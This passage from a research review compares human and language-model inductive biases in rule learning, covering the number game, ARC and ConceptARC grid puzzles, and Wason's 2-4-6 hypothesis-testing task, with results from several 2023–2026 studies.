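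A second version of Gemma 7B, fine-tuned on the correct labels instead, reached 93% accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, well above people's 84%. The training made its answers only somewhat more like people's, and they explained only 58% of the variation in people's answers. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the result is at most a hint about what happens when developers reward correct answers.

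To check whether fine-tuning on human data had simply taught the model a trick for each rule, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned another version on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. It matched people about as well on those 20 as the version trained on all 112. But many of the unseen rules reuse parts of the seen ones. For example, a model trained on "circle or blue, but not both" has most of what it needs for "circle or not blue, but not both".

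They also tried two rules that Ellis had invented, "has the majority color" and "has the minority color", which share no such parts with the 112 rules. People pick up both quickly. Fine-tuning on the 112 rules made almost no difference to Gemma's answers to these two rules. Even when Gemma was also fine-tuned on the minority rule, it explained only 22% of the variation in people's answers to the majority rule.

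Loo and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly changed how readily the model used concepts it already had. If so, the 85% figure is evidence that researchers can give a language model something close to the human bias for a family of rules. It is weak evidence that a model has that bias before training on human answers, when the figure was about half.

### The rules GPT-4 states

In a separate experiment, GPT-4 had to state its current rule before labeling each new group. Loo and colleagues translated the stated rules into short programs to check which objects fit each rule.

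| Hidden rule | GPT-4's final rule | Earlier labels it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| not a circle | triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| blue or small | small triangle or small rectangle | 70% |
| circle or blue, but not both | large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% |
| same color as another object in the group | large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | 39% |

By the last group, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one for 15 of the 34 propositional rules (44%), and the Bayesian model had done so for 28 (82%). "Equivalent" means that the rule gave the right label for every object in the list. GPT-4 failed on all three rules that use exclusive-or, which accepts objects with one feature or the other but not both. It found no equivalent for any of the 78 rules about the group, while the Bayesian model found one for about 23% of them.

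GPT-4 tended to form rules by combining the features of objects it had already seen accepted. Such a rule can fit most past labels but fail on a new combination of features. For example, "small triangle or small rectangle" rejects a small circle, which the intended rule "blue or small" accepts. More than half of GPT-4's stated propositional rules were wrong, even though its accuracy in this experiment was 93%.

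The Bayesian model's vocabulary includes a single symbol for "if and only if", which helps it by making exclusive-or rules short and therefore probable. More importantly, the gap between 44% and 82% is between GPT-4 and a model of people, because there are no usable human statements to compare with. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants to describe their rules, but never analyzed the descriptions because they were much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be using.

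Loo and colleagues suggest that people, too, may build up long lists of features rather than look for short rules. This experiment can't test that idea because it has no usable descriptions from people.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 normally uses the rule it states. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96% of the time, which Loo and colleagues take as a sign that both come from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first and then the labels in the same answer, so it may just have been following its own text. It was also less accurate when asked to state a rule than when it only labeled objects. Accuracy fell from 99% to 93% on propositional rules and from 74% to 69% on rules about the group.

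### The number game

In the number game, several rules always fit the examples, so a model's answers can't be scored for accuracy, only compared with people's answers.

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the game to o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They used the same 255 example sets that people had seen, asked about every number from 1 to 100, and averaged ten runs. The instructions encouraged a direct yes or no. The standard Bayesian model's predictions were 0.56 away from o1-mini's answers and 0.36 away from people's, where 0 is a perfect match.

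Much of the difference comes from sets with a single example. Given only 15, 10, or 43, people accepted some nearby numbers and some numbers that share a property, such as other multiples of 5, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the example itself. With the pair 10 and 3, people's acceptance fell gradually with distance from the examples, but o1-mini showed little of this decline. With 70 and 15, both people and the model settled on a mathematical rule. By four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

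Bazigaran and Sohn also compared o1-mini with the altered versions of the Bayesian model. Lower scores mean a better fit.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Standard, with settings fitted to each learner | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
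| Ignores the prior and uses only the likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last three rows show opposite trends for people and o1-mini. A learner that weighs many hypotheses and ignores their size describes people well but o1-mini poorly. The best description of o1-mini, and the worst of people, is a learner that jumps to the smallest hypothesis that fits.

People probably apply the size principle, which word-learning experiments support, but only weakly. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for better theories of the same human number-game data. One theory they found fits people better than the standard model. Among other changes, each example counts as weaker evidence in that theory than it would for an ideal Bayesian learner. If each draw counted only half as much, for instance, four powers of two would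 favor "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 69 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. If people do apply the principle weakly, a model that applied it perfectly would be less like them than one that applied it loosely.

The good fit of the likelihood-only version to o1-mini shows little more than that o1-mini didn't generalize from one number, and it doesn't explain why. The hypotheses include intervals that contain just one number. After the single example 16, the smallest fitting hypothesis is the interval containing only 16, so this version rejects every other number, which is roughly what o1-mini did. The improvement in fit was concentrated in the sets with one example.

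The evidence that o1-mini prefers mathematical rules more strongly than people do is also weak. The best-fitting share of the prior for such rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, but these values came from a coarse list. A share of 1 is hard to combine with the other best description of o1-mini, the likelihood-only version, because it would remove all intervals, including the single-number intervals that make that version work so well.

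The yes-or-no format may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. After seeing only 16, a careful learner might think every other number is less than 50% likely to fit the rule, and would then answer "no" every time. People also had to answer yes or no, but their scores average the different hunches of at least nine individuals, while o1-mini's scores average ten runs of the same model. A fairer comparison would ask each person and each model for a probability, as Tenenbaum did with people. Ellis came closer to this with GPT-4 by measuring the probability it gave to "yes", and still found its judgments "decidedly different from humans".

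Three other models gave less orderly answers than o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 hardly generalized beyond the examples. Llama 3 8B, at its least random setting, often accepted nearly every number or none. A GPT-4o model did somewhat better than either. The o1-mini results therefore come from the most humanlike model in the study.

### Suspicious coincidences

Padmanabhan and colleagues examined whether language models, like people, settle on a narrower rule as they see more examples. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people mostly accept numbers that end in 3, although "odd numbers" also fits. The researchers gave five chat models number-game sets that each fit at least two of 33 mathematical rules, then checked which rule best matched each model's yes answers. If a model is sensitive to suspicious coincidences, its answers should move closer to the fitting rule that covers the fewest numbers as the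 examples accumulate.

A second game uses 500 well-known cities, with categories such as "in Europe" and "in the northern hemisphere". Each larger set adds a city to a smaller one, so the effect of one more example is easy to see. In the number game, a set of four numbers usually does not extend one of the sets of three. However, nobody has collected human answers for the city game.

With the plain prompt, which used the wording given to people, the models showed no clear narrowing in either game. Many of them barely discriminated between numbers. Llama 3 8B accepted 85% of the numbers and GPT-3.5 accepted 4%, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o was a slight exception, improving a little with three or four examples. A lack of knowledge about numbers can't explain its weak result, because it answered questions such as whether a number is prime or divisible by 4 almost perfectly.

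Two other prompts produced different results. One showed the model a couple of solved problems whose answers named a rule and then applied it. The other listed the properties of every number involved before asking the question, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square, and a power of 2. With the list of properties, GPT-4o's narrowing in the number game closely matched people's. The solved problems produced a similar trend in GPT-4o. Results for the other four models were mixed. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for example, improved a good deal on cities but less on numbers.

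Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that language models can detect suspicious coincidences when given the possible hypotheses. That fits Ellis's finding that a language model works well at proposing hypotheses for a separate Bayesian calculation. However, the properties in the prompt came from the researchers' own list of 33 rules, so the prompt supplied much of what the prior supplies in the Bayesian model. The prompt also let a model give narrow answers without reasoning about how improbable the examples would be under a broader rule. If the prompt describes 93, 43, 83 and 53 as odd and ending in 3, the model can accept only numbers whose descriptions include every property the examples share.

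Changing who picks the examples would show whether a model is reasoning about sampling or matching descriptions. A model that reasons about sampling should narrow its answers when the program draws the numbers from its rule, but not when a player picks them. The program produced the numbers in every prompt here, so this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

GPT-4o narrows too little and o1-mini too much, and written reasoning may explain the difference. When the prompt included solved problems with reasons, GPT-4o also narrowed too much, accepting only 11% of the numbers, less than half the human rate. Perhaps a model that has to justify each yes by naming a rule rejects numbers that people would accept on a hunch. This is a guess from two studies with different prompts, and a direct test would run one model with and without written reasoning on the same sets.

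### Where the bias might sit in a base model

Most of the models discussed so far had been through post-training. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) tested only small base models, five in total, from the Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 families. The models had to continue a list of four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers. All five raised the probability of other members of the category more than that of other words. Models can therefore pick up concepts from a few positive examples before any post-training.

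The researchers also proposed an explanation of how the models do this. They measured how a model's internal representation of the fourth word in a list changed when the other three came before it. They could predict most of the predictable part of this change by averaging the representations of the four words and then applying one fixed transformation that strengthens some features and weakens others. The same transformation worked for categories they had not used to estimate it. A more flexible method that could reweight the features differently for each list did no better.

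On this account, a base model has a standing tendency to treat some features as more relevant than others, and doesn't go through a list of candidate rules. For instance, it may generally give more weight to whether a word names a bird than to whether its second letter is a vowel. This tendency comes from predicting text and acts as a prior.

However, the task doesn't show whether the tendency is humanlike. The categories came from people, so the models must share some human sense of what goes together, but the test only compared members of a category with non-members. It never tested which category a model chooses when two fit the same examples, as "powers of two" and "even numbers" can in the number game. Most of the categories were also familiar, so a model could have seen them as lists in its training text.

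### Results from 2026

Most of these models are several generations old as of late 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the largest rerun on newer models in *CogGym*. They converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 models, with reasoning switched on where a model offered it. On the text-only experiments, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when half of the human participants were used to predict the other half. Most of the experiments cover topics such as moral judgment and other people's beliefs, so these figures don't measure rule learning specifically.

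The collection includes the number game, and Wu and colleagues describe one set in detail. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people said that the program was likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, explaining that 41 is odd like the others. Wu and colleagues interpret this as people staying unsure whether the rule is "odd numbers" or "numbers in the teens and thirties", while models adopt the first compact rule that fits.

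Bazigaran and Sohn drew the same contrast with much weaker models, but a single example is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues chose this one because it was one of the largest disagreements they could find, and only 11 people answered the question, so 18% is two people. Under Tenenbaum's model, 41 is a good candidate because it is odd and just above the largest example, so the models may be closer to the Bayesian account than people are in this case.

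The spread of answers over many experiments is better evidence for the tendency to commit. When Wu and colleagues ran a model repeatedly on the same question, its answers varied less than those of different people. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, and Claude Opus about 10%. Models came much closer to the human distribution when asked to estimate how a group of people would respond. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical distance from that distribution on text experiments fell from 0.29 to 0.11. A model can evidently estimate the range of human answers fairly well and still give nearly the same answer each time it is asked for its own. Testing how well a model predicts people's choices therefore doesn't measure how it chooses.

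The rerun also included Centaur, a version of the Llama 3.1 70B base model that researchers fine-tuned on the results of many psychology experiments. Centaur explained 42% of the variation on text experiments, less than the 48% for the ordinary chat version of the same model. So Gemma 7B's close match to people after fine-tuning may hold only for tasks much like the ones it trained on.

All 50 models except Centaur had been post-trained, so the collection can't show whether base models are more or less like people than post-trained ones. Among open models, larger ones were more like people. After controlling for size, Wu and colleagues found that newer models were no closer to people on text experiments than older ones.

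The most recent study, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), compares the mistakes people and reasoning models make when searching for a rule, using short programs that reproduce each wrong answer. Both have a bias toward simple rules, and their most common error is picking the wrong attribute. But models add arithmetic that doesn't belong in 10 to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people, and the two groups find different problems hard.

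People also tend to produce wrong rules that fit the early examples better than the late ones. Of the models tested, only GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, did the same, and only at its highest reasoning effort setting. At that setting, 36% of its wrong rules partly matched the examples from the start of the sequence, and 22% matched those from the end. At the low and medium settings, the model was less accurate than people, and a statistical classifier could reliably tell the two apart. Changing how long the model reasoned, without changing its weights, therefore changed how humanlike its errors looked.

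## Do reasoning models solve grid puzzles with the concepts people use?

Grid puzzles allow far more rules than the number game, where researchers can list most of the plausible ones in advance. The best-known set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet released in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of colored grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce its output with every cell correct. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors.

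ARC assumes a humanlike inductive bias. Chollet built it on priors "designed to be as close as possible to innate human priors" (quoted in Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). A solver should see objects instead of individual cells, have a sense of number, recognize basic shapes and spatial relations, and prefer simple combinations of these ideas to complicated ones.

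ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, groups its puzzles by the concept they test. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below", with ten puzzles for each. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks if each grid counts as one. The designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

### The rules behind correct answers

Beger and colleagues gave the 480 tasks to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models read each grid as rows of digits, one digit per color, then produced an output grid and stated the rule. For comparison, the team used unpublished data from the 2023 study, in which people solved the tasks as pictures and wrote down their rules.

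The researchers then sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses the concept the puzzle was meant to test, and an incorrect rule fails on them. The table shows which kind of rule came with each solver's correct answers. The models could also run Python code.

| Solver | Tasks solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
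|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers rested on an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Strictly, only the unintended rules reflect an inductive bias, because an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. Unintended rules account for most of the gap between these two models and people, at about 20% for o3 and Gemini and 3% for people. The models relied on incorrect rules only slightly more often than people did.

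### A rule about color numbers

In one task, the demonstrations show a line of colored cells, and the output is a single cell with the color in the middle. One person's rule was to select the middle color, while Claude's was to find the values that occur least often, sort them from low to high, and return the second smallest.

In an invented example, the cells are red, yellow and orange, which ARC's usual code writes as 2, 4 and 7. Both rules fit, because 4 is in the middle cell and is also the second smallest value. If the order changes to yellow, red and orange, or 4, 2 and 7, the middle cell holds 2, but Claude's rule still returns 4. The designers meant the numbers to be arbitrary labels, and someone looking at colors would have no reason to rank yellow between red and orange.

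Claude's rule fit the real demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test grid, so the usual scoring would count the task as solved. Gemini stated a very similar rule and also got the right grid, while o3 stated the intended rule.

Other unintended rules don't involve color numbers. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude had to find the bottom shape, and it chose the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This works when covering a shape hides many of its cells, but would fail if the top shape were a thin outline. Few of the models' rules for this group of puzzles mentioned depth.

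An unintended rule often leads to a wrong answer. The published percentages imply that o3 stated an unintended rule on about 137 tasks and got 61 of them wrong, while it stated the intended rule on about 275 and got 11 wrong. Scoring by accuracy therefore penalizes unintended rules, but o3 still answered correctly on more than half of the tasks where it stated one.

### Pictures and digits

People saw pictures and the models read digits, so part of the difference may come from the format. People might use the same shortcuts if they had to read rows of digits. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this, and that their point is that high scores on digit grids don't justify other researchers' conclusion that the models have humanlike abstraction. That is a fair criticism of the scores, but it doesn't show that the models have different inductive biases from people, which would require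 giving both the same input.

The team also gave the models pictures, and accuracy fell sharply. The last two columns below cover all rules that fit the demonstrations, whether or not the final grid was correct, and show what share of them were unintended. These shares are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Solved, digits | Solved, pictures | Intended rule stated, pictures | Unintended share, digits | Unintended share, pictures |
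|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 24% | 32% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 14% | 20% | 17% |

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Many of the wrong grids had the wrong dimensions or slightly misplaced objects. Accuracy can therefore understate how often models find humanlike rules from pictures, and overstate it when the puzzles are given as digits.

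For o3, the unintended share hardly changed, so the digit format can't be the whole explanation. Among correct answers from pictures, 19% of o3's came with an unintended rule, compared with 3% of people's. This is the fairest comparison in the study, although it covers only 140 answers from o3. Gemini and Claude solved too few picture tasks to compare. The picture tasks still involved numbers, because the models had to answer in digits and could use Python to process the image.

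In a separate test, the team replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "&" for 2, and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles from the original ARC. Accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the numeric code and might be using shortcuts based on it. But rows of punctuation may simply be harder for a language model to read, and the team didn't report which rules GPT-5.2 used in either version.

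### The missing human rules

About a fifth of the rules from people who solved a task were missing or too vague to classify. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since only 9% of the classified rules were. But some people may have written vague rules because their ideas were vague, so the true share may well be above 9%.

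The 2023 study also didn't collect rules from people who got a task wrong, and they should be more likely to use unintended rules. People share wrong ideas about these puzzles. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved about 90% of them in one experiment and 80% in the other. Different people who failed a puzzle often submitted the same wrong grid.

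*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* rebuilt wrong answers to ARC puzzles as short programs, which can be run on the demonstrations to check their fit without anyone having to state a rule. Among people's rebuilt errors, 1.7% came from a program that fit every demonstration. The figure was 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study. The comparison is rough because the human and model figures cover different sets of puzzles and the method could rebuild only about half of the errors, but the difference is in the same direction as in the hand classification. A stronger model may be better at discarding rules that fail on an example, so a larger share of its remaining errors would come from rules that fit.

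### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model could solve a puzzle with one rule and state a different one. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model gave with it. For digit grids, the two matched in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. The percentages for pictures were similar.

This check can't show which rule the model used when the intended and unintended rules give the same output, because a correct grid matches both. As with GPT-4 on the logical rules, the model may also have just followed its own text. Wrong answers are more informative, because when o3 states an unintended rule and produces exactly the wrong grid that the rule predicts, it probably wasn't using the intended rule. Only about nine of o3's answers failed the check, so at least 50 of its 61 wrong answers with unintended rules must fit this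 description.

The stated rules also varied between runs. The team ran each model three times on 48 tasks, and the rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of them, though the overall proportions were stable. A model's inductive bias on these puzzles therefore looks more like a set of probabilities than a fixed choice.

These results don't isolate the effect of reward training, because all three systems are reasoning models and the study has no base versions of them. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning first, solved only 15% of the digit tasks, and the team didn't classify its rules. The results of varying o3's reasoning effort are also inconclusive. Moving from low to medium effort added about 5 intended rules and 37 unintended ones without Python, but about 45 intended and 4 unintended ones with it.

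### More test inputs for each rule

One way to tell which rule a model is using, without asking it to state the rule, is to test it on more inputs per puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that generates new puzzles by combining a layout, a way to select objects, and an action to apply to them. The resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. Reviewers found problems in 6% of the puzzles, and the team fixed them. An independent annotator who saw only the puzzles identified the intended concept 97% of the time.

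The team tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If it had either applied the right rule perfectly or failed completely on each puzzle, it would have solved all ten on 63% of them. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance of solving each input, it would have solved all ten on about 1%.

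A model could partially succeed because it used an unintended rule that agrees with the intended one on some inputs, or because it knew the right rule but made slips when copying a large grid. Mondorf and colleagues didn't collect stated rules, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. They also didn't test people on the new puzzles, so it's unclear how often a person would get all ten right.

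Differences between concepts are hard to interpret too. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the inputs for "center" but 33% for "count". In the original ConceptARC, counting was among the models' best concepts, with o3 scoring 80% and people 61%. The original puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, while the new ones show it as stripes over the input grid. The low score for "count" may be due more to this format than to difficulty with the concept of number.

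More examples did help a small network of about 18 million parameters that the team trained from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations. It solved all ten inputs on 2% of the puzzles with three demonstrations per puzzle, and on 58% with 24. Extra examples rule out more unintended rules, but they also give a small network more training data, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### What the models represent internally

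Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal states just after it had read a puzzle's third demonstration. They measured how often the states for two puzzles with the same label were closer together than those for two puzzles with different labels, where chance is 50%. In the layer where grouping by operation was strongest, the figure was 73% for puzzles that share an operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, and 65% for puzzles that share a ConceptARC concept. Matching the puzzles for visual features such as grid size and color lowered the operation figure only to 72%.

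So the model groups the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the designers had in mind. People might group them the same way, but nobody asked people to sort these puzzles. Recoloring and moving are ordinary human ideas, and half of the 16 concepts are themselves operations, such as "copy" and "clean up". The finding is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't alter the model's internal state to see whether its answers changed.

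### Near-perfect scores

The best current models have little room left to improve on these benchmarks. The table shows November 2026 entries from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the tests. ARC-AGI-1 is the current name of the original ARC, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 is a series of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by playing.

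| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

A model that solves 98.5% of the puzzles can't often rely on rules that give wrong outputs on the test grids. But it could rely on any rule that gives the right outputs, such as Claude's rule about the second-smallest value, and you can't tell from the score which one it used.

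ARC-AGI-3 seems to offer a closer look at a player's concepts, because the player has to act on its idea of the rules many times. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The model also kept notes in its own compact symbolic code, recording where objects were and how they interacted. ARC Prize compared Astra's action counts with people's, but did not compare its notes with how people describe the games. Astra's best score was 99.9% when the system preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, but 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep.

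Asking a model to use the same rule in several ways reveals more than a single score. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the usual way. For each puzzle, they also had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backward from an output to an input. They passed all five of these tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. Some drop is inevitable with five tests instead of one, and there is no human score for comparison.

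With the programs, one can check whether a model follows its own rule. When a model wrote a program that solved the puzzle's demonstrations and test grid but made a mistake on another test, its answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. The three researchers take this as evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. Some disagreement is built into the measure, since a fully correct program can't agree with a wrong answer. The 21% of cases where the program and answer agreed are more relevant to inductive bias, because both departed from the benchmark's rule, as one would expect if the model consistently followed an unintended rule.

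Classifying the models' stated rules by hand still gives the most direct evidence of which concepts they use, but this evidence covers only o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The 27% figure may be too high or too low for the models that now score above 98%.

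## Do people and language models test their guesses in the same way?

In the number game and the grid puzzles, the researcher chooses the examples. Scientists and programmers who are debugging usually have to choose which cases to check, and if they choose poorly, they can go on believing a wrong rule for a long time. The best-known experiment on how people make that choice starts with the triple 2, 4, 6.

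### Wason's experiment

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule relating three numbers. The hidden rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". The students wrote down new triples, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each triple fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

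Six students named the hidden rule correctly at their first announcement, and 21 found it in the end. The most common wrong first announcement was "numbers increasing by two", and others included "consecutive even numbers" and "equal steps". Any triple that fits one of these rules also fits the hidden rule, so a student who tried only such triples heard "yes" every time.

The six students who were right the first time had tried about eight triples each before announcing a rule, and the 22 who were wrong had tried fewer than four. Wason also compared each triple with the reasons the student had already given, and divided the number of mismatches by the number of matches. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that went against their own reasons.

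Three students announced a rule, heard that it was wrong, and later announced the same rule in different words. One said that the middle number was the average of the other two, tried three more triples, and then said that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two.

The starting triple is also partly to blame. If 2, 4, 6 had been drawn at random from the triples of numbers up to 100 that fit the rule, the size principle would favor "rising by two" over "increasing" by about 1,700 to 1, because 96 such triples rise by two and 161,700 increase. But Wason chose the starting triple and the students chose the later ones (weak sampling), so a "yes" to 8, 10, 12 should not have favored either rule. Someone whose first guess is "any increasing numbers" can solve the task without a single good test, so the experiment measures inductive bias as well as how people test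 their guesses.

### What a positive test can refute

Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987) objected to that reading in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. A positive test tries a case that should fit the hidden rule if the current guess is right, and a negative test tries a case that shouldn't. People prefer positive tests, but a positive test can still refute the guess if the case doesn't fit the rule. Whether that is possible depends on how the guess relates to the rule.

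Suppose a player guesses "rising by two" and tries four triples. The table shows the answers under three possible hidden rules.

| Triple | Kind of test | "Any increasing numbers" | "Three even numbers" | "Consecutive even numbers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 10 | positive | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | positive | yes | no (refutes the guess) | no (refutes the guess) |
| 2, 4, 7 | negative | yes (refutes the guess) | no | no |
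| 6, 4, 2 | negative | no | yes (refutes the guess) | no |

If the hidden rule is "any increasing numbers", the guess "numbers that rise by two" is too narrow. Every triple that rises by two also increases, so every positive test gets a "yes". Only a negative test can refute the guess, and not every negative test does. Wason pointed out that a triple such as 6, 4, 2 eliminates nothing, because the player expects a "no" and gets one.

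If the hidden rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad. Negative tests always get "no", and only a positive test like 1, 3, 5 can show the mistake. If the rule is "three even numbers", the guess and the rule partly overlap, and either kind of test can show the mistake.

Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is a good habit under many realistic conditions. For example, suppose that only 10 stars in 1,000 have planets, and an astronomer's rule picks out 10 stars, of which 5 have planets. Checking a star that the rule picks out has a 1 in 2 chance of refuting the rule, while checking one of the other 990 has only a 5 in 990 chance. The habit works poorly in Wason's game because the hidden rule is so broad.

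Counting negative tests can also mislead. In a later version of the experiment, Tweney and colleagues labeled triples that fit the rule "DAX" and all others "MED". People did much better, although they made fewer negative tests of the DAX rule than usual. They treated MED as a second rule and made positive tests of it too.

### The number version with language models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Wason's game for eleven language models. That count includes three Qwen3 models twice, once with "thinking" (written-out reasoning) on and once with it off.

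Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For instance, −1, −21, −81 fits "all end in 1", "all negative", "descending" and "the last number is the smallest". In each of 45 rounds, the model gives its current guess and then tests a triple. It gets feedback on whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but never on whether its guess is right. The game counts as solved if any of its guesses was correct. To classify each test, a second model turns the latest guess into a short program that checks whether the triple fits that guess.

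The table gives results for 80 games per model with a plain prompt.

| Model | Thinking | Right before any test | Solved in the end | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 9% | 73% | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 11% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 15% | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 23% | 33% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | on | 8% | 35% | 0.32 |
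| Llama 3.3 70B | off | 5% | 21% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 13% | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 18% | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 9% | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 1% | 6% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | off | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |

Every model made more positive tests than negative ones, as most of Wason's students did. GPT-4o's first guess was right in all nine games it solved, so its tests never led it from a wrong guess to the right one.

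The last column isn't comparable with Wason's 0.24 and 1.79. Wason averaged the ratios of individual students, compared each triple with all of a student's earlier reasons, and stopped counting at the first announcement. Jhaveri and colleagues pooled the tests from all of a model's games and compared each test only with the latest guess. Unsolved games dominate the pooled ratio because each contributes all 45 tests, while a quickly solved game contributes only a few. Nobody has run these games with people. The two experiments found a preference in the same direction, but they can't show whether it is stronger in people or in models.

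Models that made relatively more negative tests tended to solve more games, whether thinking was on or off. More capable models might simply be better at both testing and solving. To rule out better starting guesses as the explanation, the researchers gave the Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that all the rules were equally probable. The association remained but was modest (a correlation of 0.34).

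Changing the prompt is a stronger test, and Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two methods psychologists had devised for people. One tells the player to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature, and the other is the DAX and MED version of the game. Across the six models with thinking on, these prompts raised success from 42% to an average of 56%, and negative tests became more common. With thinking off, the instruction to try opposites raised success by about 6 percentage points, while the DAX and MED version lowered it by about 6. More negative tests can't be the only reason for the gains, because QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59% when it was told to try opposites, though its ratio hardly changed.

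The models may also be less inclined to consider rules about signs than rules about other properties. With thinking on and a plain prompt, the six models solved about 65% of the games whose rule was a property such as "all prime" or "all end in 1", but only 14% of those about signs, such as "all positive". With the DAX and MED prompt, they solved 72% of the games about signs, perhaps because having to describe the triples that don't fit makes a model consider negative numbers. The low score with the plain prompt may be partly due to the instructions, which say that the rule is not something like "all numbers above 50", though the DAX and MED prompt contains the same warning. Without people's results on the same rules, we can't tell whether people neglect signs too.

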